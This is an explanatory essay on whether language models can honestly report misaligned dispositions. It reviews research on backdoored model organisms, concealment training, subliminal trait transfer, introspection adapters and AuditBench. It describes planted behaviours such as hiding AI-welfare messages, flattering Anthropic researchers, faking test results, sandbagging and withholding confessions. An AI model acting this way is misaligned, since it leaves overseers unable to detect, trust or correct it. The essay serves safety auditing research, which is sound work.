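# Which misaligned dispositions a language model could not report, even if it answered honestly

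## What an honest answer about oneself requires

A self-report audit checks a language model's safety by asking the model about its own goals, habits or likely behaviour. Auditors use it to look for misaligned dispositions, which are stable tendencies to act in harmful ways that the developers did not intend, either always or only under certain conditions. A badly behaved model might lie, but it might also answer honestly and still leave the tendency out because it lacks the knowledge needed to report it. People have a similar problem, since few who habitually interrupt others would list interrupting among their habits. With language models, researchers can deliberately give a model a tendency and then compare the model's answer with it.

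### How auditors ask, and why

The simplest way to ask a model about itself is a direct question with a short answer. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, asked models to say in one word whether they write secure or insecure code. They also asked models to rate themselves, for instance from 0 (extremely insecure code) to 100 (completely secure). In other audits, models predict their own behavior. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, had models estimate how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushes back, and compared the estimate with the measured rate.

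In an open interview, the questioner has no fixed list of questions and follows up on whatever the model says. The closest published test is in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a collection of models with planted flaws. An investigator agent, itself a language model, talks with the target model over many turns and then makes ten guesses about what is wrong with it. The agent can also give the target tasks and watch what it does, so this is partly an interview and partly a behavioural test.

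Asking a model about its own dispositions is useful because behavioural tests, as Blandfort and Pawar point out, reach only a small fraction of the settings it may meet once deployed. Coverage is thinnest for long tasks that involve tools and several parties, because those are expensive to build and hard to measure.

Suppose a coding assistant writes sound code for everyone except one customer, a shipping company called Halden Freight, for which it leaves small security holes. If one request in ten thousand comes from Halden, a tester who samples a thousand requests at random has about a 10% chance of including one of them, and would still have to notice the hole. Asking the model takes little effort and, if the model can answer, works even if the tester has never thought of Halden. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *Introspection Adapters* that auditing would be far easier if models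 could simply describe their behaviours in plain language.

### How a disposition gets into a model

Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of text and then fine-tune it, meaning they train it further on a much smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. Fine-tuning a model on a few thousand examples of choosing a gamble over a guaranteed sum will make it prefer gambles.

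Researchers often do this with an adapter, a small set of added weights that changes the behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A layer of the network multiplies its input $x$ by a large grid of numbers $W$. LoRA leaves $W$ alone and adds the product of two thin grids, $B$ and $A$, so that the layer computes

$$h = \left(W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA\right)x$$

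where the rank $r$ sets how thin the added grids are and $\alpha$ scales their effect. If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, training adjusts $r(d+k)$ numbers in place of $dk$. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 at rank 1, that is 8,192 numbers in place of nearly 17 million.

A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw so that they can test detection methods on it. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) built one that gives wrong answers to maths questions in English and normal answers in any other language. English is its trigger, the feature of the input that switches the behaviour on. In the Halden case, the trigger is the customer's name. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in training and that appears only when its trigger is present.

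### Stating what no document contains

Suppose the Halden assistant learned its habit from thousands of coding transcripts in which the code was weak when the request named Halden and sound otherwise. No sentence in the transcripts describes this pattern. If the assistant can still describe it, it is using out-of-context reasoning. This means that it states or uses a fact that follows from its training data, even though no training document contains that fact and none of the training data are in the prompt.

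The term comes from Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023). In *Taken out of context*, they fine-tuned models on descriptions of fictional chatbots and then prompted the models to act as those chatbots. For example, a model trained on the statement that the chatbot Pangolin speaks German should reply in German when addressed as Pangolin. When the training set contained many rewordings of each description, the largest version of GPT-3 did what the descriptions implied in 17% of cases, compared with about 2% for a model that had not been fine-tuned. Without the rewordings, it did no better than that model.

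*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether models could report facts that, unlike the one in that experiment, were not written down anywhere. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance and direction between known cities and unknown places with names such as "City 50337", using about 5,000 statements for each unknown place. One distance only places the city somewhere on a circle, but many together identify it as Paris. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that no single statement would reveal the answer. The fine-tuned models were then asked which country City 50337 is in and what people eat there, and they answered correctly more often than a baseline that corrects for lucky guesses.

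When the researchers instead gave an ordinary GPT-3.5 up to 200 of the training documents in its prompt, it did worse. They take this as a sign that the fine-tuned models had worked out the city during training and were not recalling and combining documents when they answered. But the ability was unreliable. The models failed to learn some of the mathematical functions in a parallel task, and smaller models had particular trouble with complex structures.

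The same reasoning produces a self-report when the model applies it to its own conduct instead of the city. For this reason, Bozoukov and colleagues treat a model's awareness of its trained behaviour as a form of out-of-context reasoning. A self-report audit of a fine-tuned model therefore relies on an ability that works in some cases and fails in others, and auditors would like to know in advance when it will work.

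### Five conditions for disclosure

For a model to disclose a disposition because it knows of it, five things have to hold.

1. The model encodes the disposition in a form that it can put into words (encoding).
2. If the disposition has a trigger, the model can name the trigger when the prompt does not contain it (trigger).
3. The model attributes the tendency to itself, and not merely to AI assistants in general (attribution).
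4. It recognises the tendency as what the question asks about (recognition).
5. It answers honestly (honesty).

Encoding is the least visible of these, because a model can have a habit without having any description of it. The Halden assistant might have learned something close to the idea of insecure code for Halden. But its code would have the same vulnerabilities if it had instead learned a few hundred small, unconnected reflexes, such as leaving out an input check in a certain kind of function.

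Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model, to choose either risky or safe options. They found that fine-tuning mostly added one fixed direction to the model's internal activity, whatever the text. For the safe model, the words closest to that direction included "cautious", "lowering" and equivalents in other languages. Their hypothesis, which they call fuzzy, is that the original model already represents the concept and uses it for many purposes, so pushing the model towards that representation shifts its choices and its descriptions together. If they are right, a disposition should be easier to report when it matches a concept the model already has, such as risky, insecure or flattering.

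Bozoukov and colleagues found that the internal directions that made a model describe itself as risk-seeking had almost nothing in common with those that made it describe its code as insecure. Swapping one for the other produced self-aware answers only 10 to 22% of the time. This is another reason to doubt that models have a general faculty of self-knowledge, so a model's success in reporting one disposition is little evidence that it can report another.

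The trigger condition is hardest to meet in the cases that behavioural tests miss. An auditor who has never heard of Halden Freight will ask something general, perhaps whether the assistant behaves unusually for certain types of request, so the assistant must produce the name unprompted. Training may teach the assistant to react to the name without teaching it to produce the name.

Shenoy and colleagues met a case of this. They built nine models that comply with harmful requests written in cipher, and then applied an introspection adapter, an adapter trained across many model organisms to make each one state what it had learned. The models often reported that they comply with harmful requests. They did not mention the cipher. The researchers find this unsurprising, since the names of the ciphers had appeared only in the users' messages, and the fine-tuning had taught the models to produce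 only the assistant's side of the conversation. If Halden's name likewise appears only in the requests, the assistant has had no practice in writing it. (A disposition without a trigger passes this condition for free.)

A model can give a true answer that reveals nothing specific about itself. If asked whether it ever writes code with security holes, the Halden assistant might reply that coding assistants sometimes leave out input checks. That is correct, but harmless assistants would say it too. Blandfort and Pawar designed their study to test for this. They asked each model about itself, then asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general". Answers to the general question predicted a model's behaviour about as well as answers to the personal one. Agreement between what a model says and what it does is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge until someone has run that comparison.

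Recognition fails when the model has the relevant knowledge but doesn't connect it to the question. Perhaps the Halden assistant has learned that Halden likes short code without defensive checks. If it is asked whether it sabotages anyone, the honest answer, as far as it can tell, is no, but it might describe the behavior in full if asked how its code differs between customers.

Even a small change in wording can change a model's answer. Cooney and colleagues asked a list of yes/no questions to an unmodified Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model on which many organisms are built. It had no planted objective, but it said yes when asked whether it had a hidden objective and no when asked whether it had a secret one. An organism built on the same model did have a hidden objective, and it gave the same two answers. Its yes was correct, but because the unmodified model also said yes, that answer isn't evidence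 that the organism knew about its objective.

Most work on deceptive models concerns honesty, a condition that training can shift separately from the others. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained models to admit to factual errors they had just made. Under interrogation, those models were then more likely to confess hidden objectives in sabotage tasks. The training contained no information about those objectives, so the most likely explanation is that it made the models more willing to disclose them.

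Now suppose that honesty holds. Disclosure still needs the other four conditions together, so its probability is a product:

$$P(\text{report}) = P(E)\,P(T \mid E)\,P(A \mid E,T)\,P(R \mid E,T,A)$$

where the letters stand for encoding, trigger, attribution and recognition. Four conditions that each hold nine times in ten, given the ones before, yield a report only about 66% of the time, and a single factor near zero sinks the whole product however good the others are. This is the quantity that decides how much a sincere denial is worth. A lucky guess can still produce a correct yes when one of the conditions fails, which is one reason to prefer questions that a model cannot answer with a single word.

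### Not knowing and not telling

A model that does not report a disposition may be unaware of it or may be withholding it, and the transcript can look identical in either case. Cooney and colleagues count a false statement as a lie only if the model believes it to be false, so a model trained to claim that the sky is green lies only if it still believes otherwise. It may instead have come to believe the claim, or have learned to produce the sentence as a reflex that expresses no belief. They think someone could probably train a model that has misaligned goals but is not aware enough of them to report them, even if it were honest. The essay *Will misaligned AIs know that they're misaligned?* calls a model unknowingly misaligned if it is less confident than its human overseers that it will go on to behave egregiously. By that standard, the Halden assistant is unknowingly misaligned if the security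 team that found the holes would predict the next one more confidently than the assistant would.

Many model organisms cannot show which of the two is at work, even though their makers know what they planted, because the makers also gave them concealment training, which teaches an organism not to admit its planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues added this training because, after the first round, their models often confessed readily when asked directly, which made them poor stand-ins for a model that hides something. They had an automated questioner collect conversations that ended in a confession, had another model rewrite the replies to remove the revealing parts, and trained the organisms on the rewritten versions. In some organisms the training also penalised the original confessions. Since the training is meant to produce silence, an organism's silence afterwards is not evidence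 about whether it could have answered before.

At least some of the knowledge seems to remain. Shenoy and colleagues tested two of these organisms. One gives only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic, and the other fakes solutions to impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into the code. Neither disclosed its behaviour under direct questioning, but with an introspection adapter attached, they described it in 22% and 26% of answers, respectively. A serious weakness of such adapters is that they also make models report behaviours they don't have. However, these false reports tend to come from the adapter's training examples, and the two behaviours here were outside the categories it was trained on. It is therefore more likely that the organisms already contained the information.

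A model organism that doesn't report its disposition may not be hiding it. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of publicly available organisms and found limited evidence that they hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. One family was trained to underperform on tests, and Cooney and colleagues report that its builders doubted the models thought of themselves as underperforming. Clearer evidence of ignorance comes from organisms that nobody trained to conceal anything and that still fail to describe a behaviour they plainly have.

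## Traits that show in most answers

Some fine-tuned models describe themselves quite well. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that always chose a risky option over a safe one but never labelled it as risky. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that such a model, when asked to describe its predisposition when deciding between two lotteries, answers "Risk-seeking". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on insecure code can likewise state that the code it writes is insecure.

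These traits have no trigger. If the Halden assistant left security holes for every customer, an auditor would need to ask only a general question about the code it writes.

Models can also describe their dispositions quantitatively. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions using randomly generated weights, which set how much each attribute of an option counts. They found that the models could then state the weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices, and that training improved the reports further.

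### How small a change is enough

Bozoukov and colleagues asked how little fine-tuning it takes to produce a self-report of this kind. They reused three tasks from Betley's study. One model learned to take gambles and another to write insecure code. A third learned to play Make Me Say, a game in which the model tries to get a user to say a chosen word ("ring" or "spring") without saying it first or letting the user guess the aim. After training, for example, they asked this third model to name a film whose title contains the word it was trying to make the user say.

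Each model was trained once with a large adapter across all layers and once with a rank-1 adapter, the lowest possible rank, in a single layer. The small adapter did as well as the large one on the gambling and coding tasks. It did somewhat worse on the word game, probably because that behaviour is more complex.

Next they looked for a single vector that could replace the adapter. They recorded the layer's activity $h$, the list of numbers it passes on, at the last 20 positions of a text, with the adapter and without it, and took the differences:

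$$\Delta h_i = h_{\text{LoRA},i} - h_{\text{base},i}$$

If the adapter does something different at each position, these differences point in many directions. If it does much the same thing everywhere, they line up. The researchers extracted the main direction $v$ (the first principal component) and added it to the original model, with no adapter attached:

$$h_{\text{steered}} = h_{\text{base}} + \alpha v$$

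where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A vector used in this way is called a steering vector. They also trained a second one from scratch, adjusting it until the original model was likely to produce the completions in the training data. The table gives the share of answers in which each version described its trained behaviour.

| Version of the model | Gambles | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
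| Large adapter, all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-1 adapter, one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Vector extracted from the rank-1 adapter | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

Adding one fixed vector, a list of numbers, to one layer is enough to make a model describe itself as a gambler. Such traits may be easy for a model to state because the adapter adds nearly the same vector whatever the text is about. The vector is therefore present both when the model picks a lottery and when an auditor asks about lotteries. This fits Wang and colleagues' hypothesis that one existing concept underlies both the choices and the self-description. If this explanation is right, a habit that appeared only for Halden would be absent from most interviews.

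### Self-knowledge, or a louder concept

It is less clear that the model knows anything about itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* says that a model needs privileged access to its own internals to describe a learned tendency, and takes the steering-vector result as a sign that the awareness is at least partly introspective. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* suggests more cautiously that the mechanism may be related to the one that lets models notice a concept researchers have injected into their activity.

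But a simpler explanation is that the vector makes everything connected with risk more prominent. The model would then pick the risky lottery, and it would also answer "risk" when asked "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" That answer would be true, but the model would not have reached it by introspection.

An auditor might not care how a true answer comes about, since it is useful either way, but the difference matters when the question changes. A model with an amplified concept of risk might also call other assistants risk-seeking, which would fail the attribution condition. The example questions that Bozoukov and colleagues print all concern the model itself, so they cannot detect this. Plunkett's result is some evidence for a richer kind of self-knowledge, because it is hard to see how amplifying one concept would produce a correct list of several weights.

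Bozoukov and colleagues conclude that self-awareness is specific to a domain, and that models may take on separate "self-aware personas" without any unified awareness. They base this partly on the failed swap between the gambling and insecure-code vectors. The cosine similarities between these vectors ranged from −0.27 to 0.19, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The researchers also removed from each vector the part that lay along the other, and both vectors worked as well as before.

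This is weaker evidence against a general faculty of self-knowledge than it first appears. The removal test adds little because nearly perpendicular vectors share little that can be removed. Even at the largest overlap, −0.27, the vector loses less than 4% of its length. Low similarity is also weak evidence, since Wang and colleagues got appreciably different vectors when they retrained on the same mathematical function with a new random seed. And a gambling vector should fail to make a model call its code insecure, because a model that merely gambles doesn't write insecure code. If the original model had one general ability to describe itself, that ability would be in the original weights, and the two vectors would still differ because each supplies only the thing to be described. The experiments don't rule out such a faculty, but they don't demonstrate it either.

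Whether a model can report a trait depends on how the model was trained as well as on the trait. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on the inputs and outputs of unnamed functions, such as $3x+2$. With an adapter in one early layer, the model could usually describe the function afterwards. With adapters in all layers it almost never could, probably because the larger adapter overfitted, meaning it learned the particular examples too closely. Both models were trained on the same examples, so someone who had read all the training data could not have told which one could describe the function.

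### What the AuditBench models confess

AuditBench is a harder test than asking a model, "Do you write secure or insecure code?" That question identifies the behavior at issue, and a model guessing at random would be right half the time.

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models by instilling each of 14 behaviours in two ways and then applying two kinds of concealment training. The main models are all versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play PRISM-4, a fictitious assistant. Some of the behaviours, such as flattering the user or adding a little self-promotion, show in many answers. Others appear only in certain situations. One model hides messages about AI welfare in its output, but only when it identifies its task as generating synthetic data, and another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

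The researchers planted behaviours by demonstration and by description. To demonstrate a behaviour, they fine-tuned the model on 6,000 conversations, half of them meant to show the behaviour and half ordinary chat. To describe it, they fine-tuned the model on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which testers had observed the behaviour in PRISM-4. A model fine-tuned on these documents adopts the behaviour when its instructions say that it is PRISM-4.

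The milder concealment training uses only supervised fine-tuning on the rewritten replies. The harsher kind, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), also penalises the original confessions.

Sheshadri and colleagues report that, before either kind of further training, the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and those trained on demonstrations on about 9%. After KTO, these rates fell to about 2% and 1% respectively. A reply counted as a confession only if it stated the actual behaviour in response to a prompt unrelated to that behaviour. In some tests, the researchers wrote the opening words of the reply.

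The document-trained models' higher confession rate is unsurprising, because their training text repeatedly describes what PRISM-4 does, and a model playing PRISM-4 can repeat what it has read. Harmful habits that arise by accident are unlikely to come with thousands of documents describing them, so the 9% is the better guide to what an auditor could expect. Sheshadri and colleagues call even that figure a surprising demonstration of introspection, since these models had seen only examples.

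The 9% is an average, and what it means for an audit depends on how the confessions are distributed across models. If every model confessed on 9% of prompts, independently each time, an auditor who tried 50 prompts on a model would get at least one confession more than 99% of the time. If one model in eleven always confessed and the others never did, more prompts would not help. Sheshadri and colleagues report that most of the demonstration-trained models do not confess reliably, though some of them confess when the opening of the reply is supplied. So at least some of these models hold information that a plain question doesn't reliably bring out.

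That is also a reason not to read too much into the gap between 9% here and 85% for the insecure-code model. Bozoukov and colleagues named the relevant trait in the question and asked for one word. An AuditBench model had to work out what was worth mentioning, which is closer to a real audit where the auditor doesn't know what to look for. Part of the gap may come from a failure to recognize what was relevant rather than a lack of knowledge.

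Flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion show up in ordinary replies, and the investigator agent reliably found them just by chatting with the models. Traits that show in most answers may be the easiest for a model to report, but asking about them adds the least information because they are also the easiest to observe.

Real cases may be harder than these. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's representations, so their models may be easier to audit than ones whose behaviour emerged more diffusely. If the same holds for self-report, even the 9% figure is optimistic for real cases.

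### Knowing a trait without knowing its origin

A model can report a trait but not where it came from. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded every reply that broke the number format and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the "student", on 10,000 of the rest. The student's training data did not include the instruction about owls. GPT-4.1 nano named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and over 60% of the time after it. Students trained on numbers from a model without the instruction showed no comparable shift. The researchers call this transfer of a trait subliminal learning.

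The transfer of traits seems to depend on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Cloud and colleagues prove that if a teacher takes one small training step towards some goal, a student that starts from the same weights and imitates the teacher's outputs will not move away from that goal, whatever data it imitates the teacher on. The proof does not show whether the student will move enough to notice. In the experiments, traits did not pass reliably between models with different starting weights.

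When asked for its favourite animal, the student says owl, but this reports the trait only in a thin sense, because naming the owl is also the behaviour being measured. If someone asked it *why*, it would probably have no basis for an answer. When Cloud and colleagues put the number sequences into the prompt of an ordinary GPT-4.1 nano, its preferences did not change. A language model instructed to look for traces of the trait could not reliably find any, and neither could people who read through the most frequent outputs. An auditor might therefore learn from an honest interview that something is wrong, but not which training data to remove. For the same reason, a model's assurance that nothing in its training could have made it harmful is very weak evidence.

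Harmful traits can pass in the same way. Cloud and colleagues tested this with a GPT-4.1 teacher that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. They removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. Students trained on the remaining numbers still gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time to eight neutral prompts such as "hey I feel bored", compared with less than 1% for control students. When students were trained on correct and harmless-looking solutions to school maths problems instead, the rate was about 8%. The students also made slightly more false statements on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy. These tests measured the students' conduct but did not include questions about whether they were harmful, so they don't show whether such a student would call itself misaligned as readily as the student in the owl experiment says "owl".

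Several papers from 2026 differ on how general the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that in open models the effect rises and then falls as the adapter's rank increases, and disappears when training adjusts all the weights. In Qwen2.5-7B, a preference for cats transferred most strongly at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins did not transfer. They saw no effect in Llama 3.1. They could not examine the OpenAI models behind the owl result in the same way, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

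Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, give reason to think that the trait is in the data even when the student fails to pick it up. Let $s^*$ be the teacher's hidden instruction and $s$ any instruction that one might try in its place. The average loss of the original model on the teacher's replies, which measures how badly it predicts them under $s$, splits into two parts:

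$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \mathbb{E}_x\, H\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*)\big) + \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x, s)\big)$$

Here $x$ is a request and $p$ gives the probabilities of the possible replies. The first part is the randomness in the teacher's replies, which does not depend on $s$. The second part measures how much the replies under $s$ differ from the teacher's, and it is zero when $s$ is the teacher's instruction. So with unlimited data, no other instruction fits better than the teacher's, and under mild conditions none fits equally well.

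To find the instruction, the researchers train an artificial prompt, made of vectors instead of words, until it fits the data. They then ask the same model to put that prompt into words, and keep the wordings that best predict the data. This method named the right animal in 18 of 20 trials, compared with 7 for the best earlier method. It also worked on data from which students had learned nothing. Two changes to the students' training then brought out the effect in models that had shown no sign of it: adding meaningless tokens to the system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation), and training only the table that turns tokens into vectors.

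A model can put the teacher's instruction into words, but only after someone has built a special prompt from the training data and checked the model's answers against that data, and an ordinary interview includes neither step.

Even if a model reports its trait correctly, the report may suggest the wrong source for that trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) compared 30 traits at a time and found that in 678 of 900 cases, another trait increased more in the student than the teacher's own trait did. For example, a teacher that favours emerald can raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than its probability of answering "emerald". They found such patterns in five open models, including Llama 3.1. However, they measured changes in probability, which can be too small to change what a model says. All their students also used rank-8 adapters,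 so the result does not rule out that the effect depends on adapters.

One clear case is enough to establish the difference between a trait and its origin, and the owl experiment is such a case. It is still uncertain how often developers would pass on a trait this way without meaning to.

One of the sceptical results is that a preference that looked general depended on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a student to prefer wolves under Qwen's default system prompt, which says that the model is Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. With that prompt, the student named the wolf in up to 50% of its answers. With no system prompt, the figure was about 13%, not far above the untrained model's 9%. An auditor who left the prompt out could therefore get an honest answer that was accurate for that conversation but misdescribed how the model behaves for its users.

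## Models trained to disclose what they learned

A fine-tuned model that leaves out a habit may lack the information or merely fail to bring it up. Training it to describe itself can help show which is true. If it then reports the habit correctly, the information was probably there. Training that only teaches models to admit what they already know, rather than to describe what they have learned, should help less with dispositions that a model would leave out of an honest answer.

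### How an introspection adapter works

The introspection adapter builds on Diff Interpretation Tuning, an earlier method that trains one adapter to make a fine-tuned model describe how its behaviour changed. Shenoy and colleagues write that this method worked for narrow behaviours produced by one type of fine-tuning but didn't generalise well to others. They extended it with larger models, a much wider range of behaviours and an extra stage of training.

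The researchers first train models to have known habits. To make a deceptive car mechanic, for example, they instruct the original model to play down safety problems, collect its replies and fine-tune a copy of the model on them. They then pair the fine-tuned model with a short first-person description of its habit. The full collection has nearly 700 such models in eight categories. One mentions tidal pools whatever the topic, another introduces errors only when asked to fix spelling, and another always chooses the cheapest home.

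If the training data contained the description, the organism could learn it from there. For the organisms that follow a simple rule, such as the one that picks the cheapest home, the researchers therefore had another model rewrite the replies to remove any statement of the rule, so that the organism practiced following the rule without stating it.

The next step is to train the introspection adapter. Each organism consists of the original model $M$ and its own adapter $\Delta_i$, which stays fixed from here on. The researchers attach a second adapter, $A$, which is the same for every organism. They ask a general question, such as whether the model has unusual characteristics that it shows only for certain prompts, and adjust $A$ to make the right description more probable. The loss is

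$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\mathbb{E}_{(M_i,x,y)}\left[\log p_{M\oplus\Delta_i\oplus A}(y\mid x)\right]$$

where $M_i$ is the organism $M\oplus\Delta_i$, $x$ is the question, $y$ is the correct description and $\oplus$ means attaching an adapter. Since $A$ is shared, no single description will do for all the organisms, and the answer has to depend on $\Delta_i$. The adapter could still memorise which organism goes with which description, so the researchers test it on organisms that it has not met.

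A second stage deals with invented reports. Shenoy and colleagues hold back a tenth of the behaviours from the first stage, let the adapter describe them, and have a language model score each description from 1 to 10 for accuracy. They then form pairs in which the better description $y^+$ scores at least 7 and the worse one $y^-$ at least two points less. They also use the true description as a better answer and descriptions of unrelated behaviours as worse ones. The training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

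$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_A(y^+\mid x)}{p_0(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_A(y^-\mid x)}{p_0(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

where $p_0$ gives the probabilities after the first stage, $p_A$ gives the current ones, $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the adapter comes to favour the accurate description over the inaccurate one more strongly than it did before. The researchers found that this stage made reports more accurate, both for held-out organisms from the training categories and for AuditBench.

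However, every organism in the training set has learned some behaviour, even if it is only to act as a safety-conscious medical expert, so the adapter never gets an example in which the right answer is that there is nothing to report. The second stage penalises reporting the wrong behaviour, but it doesn't teach the adapter when to report none.

The labels also record the habit an organism was trained on, whether or not the organism learned it. In one category, only 6 to 15% of the training examples showed the habit, and some of the resulting organisms never displayed it in tests. The adapter was still trained to make these organisms say they had it. Leaving them out made little difference to the results for a 14-billion-parameter model. A report from an introspection adapter is therefore closer to a description of the model's training data than to a prediction of its behavior.

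### What the adapter finds in AuditBench

The AuditBench organisms are a demanding test because they were trained to conceal their behaviour and the adapter's training included no organisms built in the same way. Shenoy and colleagues report that the investigator agent identified the planted behaviour in 59% of its investigations when it could use both the adapter and chat, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that reads a model's internal activity. When they questioned the organisms directly with the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 correctly described the planted behaviour at least once.

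Only part of the 59% is due to self-report. In the original AuditBench runs, Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent succeeded about 37% of the time with chat alone, so the adapter adds about 22 percentage points if the two sets of runs are comparable. The agent also succeeds if any one of its ten guesses is right, so it isn't penalized for nine wrong ones.

"At least once" is a low bar for the other figure, because AuditBench includes common faults such as flattery, and a model that makes many claims about itself will sometimes name one of these by luck. Estimating how much of the 50 is luck would require counting how often organisms without a given behaviour claim to have it.

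The grading is lenient as well. Shenoy and colleagues told the grading model to accept "I have issues with response length" as a correct report from a model that writes overlong replies, and a claim of underperforming in maths from a model that underperforms only in number theory. By that standard, the Halden assistant would probably get credit for saying that it writes insecure code, even if it never mentioned Halden. This is reasonable for a first warning that an auditor can follow up, but it means that a "correct description" may leave out the trigger, as it did for the organisms that obey harmful requests in cipher.

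It is also unclear whether the adapter still leads. AuditBench's developers later found that about 11% of the training pairs for the KTO models had a user's message where the assistant's reply should have been. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all their experiments. In the corrected results, scaffolded text completion reached 58.0%. With this tool, a second model writes many different openings and the target continues them as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

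The scores of 58.0% and 59% probably come from different models, so their closeness doesn't establish a tie. The 53% that Shenoy and colleagues give for the next-best tool is consistent with the original runs, in which the best tools scored a little above 50%. The adapter might do better or worse on the corrected organisms, and only running it on them would settle this. Even on identical models, a one-point gap would mean very little in a benchmark with 14 behaviours. The safest reading is that the adapter is among the best tools available and that its lead is unproven.

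The text-completion tool's strong performance matters for self-report audits because using it doesn't involve asking the model about itself. A related tool has the target write the user's messages. When Sheshadri and colleagues used it on the organism that flatters Anthropic researchers, the organism wrote messages from users who introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers. The agent then tried such messages and saw the favouritism. An organism can evidently reveal information in one kind of text that it doesn't give when asked to describe itself.

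### Familiar habits and old ones

Shenoy and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that ordinary questions miss a lot. They trained adapters for three sizes of Qwen3, an open model family, and tested them on behaviours held out from training. With the adapters, correct reports rose from 37.7% of answers for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 77.3% for the 14-billion-parameter model. Without them, the rate stayed below 10% at every size.

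Nobody had trained these organisms to hide anything, so concealment is an unlikely explanation for what they failed to report without the adapter. With the adapter, they reported most of it. Within this size range, larger models were no better at reporting their habits unaided, so these results don't support the expectation that self-report will improve by itself as models grow.

The 77.3% covers only new behaviours of familiar kinds. The adapter might never have been trained on an organism that plays down fire risks, but it had been trained on many others that play a harmful character. In a separate test on the 14-billion-parameter model, adapters trained on seven categories got 64.4% on held-out behaviours from those categories. On AuditBench, the rate of correct reports rose from 1.9% with one training category to 10.0% with five, and then stopped rising. So at this size, an adapter that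 describes most new examples of a familiar type describes only about one in ten of an unfamiliar type. The lower rate applies whenever an auditor is looking for a kind of disposition that nobody thought to include in the training.

The choice of training organisms also affects the adapter's reports on the same target. On the AuditBench organisms with more obviously misaligned behaviours, adapters trained without the benign role-players gave correct reports 40.5% of the time on average, compared with 25.6% for adapters trained with them. Shenoy and colleagues suggest that so many harmless examples made the adapter less likely to predict a harmful behaviour. Chance differences between training runs explain some of the variation in such comparisons. But if they are right, a report depends partly on what is in the target and partly on how common harmful behaviours were in the adapter's training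 examples.

All of these tests apply the adapter to behaviours that someone added to the model the adapter started from. A developer auditing a new model often worries more about behaviours the model already had. To simulate this case, the researchers took the two concealment-trained organisms that had described their behaviour in 22% and 26% of answers and used each as the *original* model. They built new organisms on top of each one and trained a new adapter on those. With this adapter applied, the original models reported their behaviour in only 8% and 10% of answers.

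Shenoy and colleagues are surprised that the rate didn't fall to zero, because the adapter might have treated a behaviour present throughout its training as normal. The training labels give a more direct reason to expect a fall. If the original model already flatters Anthropic researchers, and the team trains a copy of it to introduce spelling errors too, the copy has both habits but its label mentions only the errors. Every training example therefore rewards the adapter for leaving out the flattery. On this explanation, the fall from 22–26% to 8–10% results from a bias in the adapter's training and is weak evidence about what the model knows.

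This is still a serious problem in practice. If the Halden habit dates from the assistant's main training, every organism that the developer builds from the assistant will share it, and none of the labels will include it. The developer could start from a copy of the model saved before the habit arose and apply the resulting adapter to the finished assistant. This requires having such a copy, and the adapter must still work after the training in between, which may change the model far more than the small adapters used in these experiments do.

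### Confessions to habits the model lacks

Introspection adapters also produce many false positives, in which a model reports behaviors it did not learn. Shenoy and colleagues found this problem especially pronounced in the original model, which was the closest these experiments had to a model with nothing to disclose.

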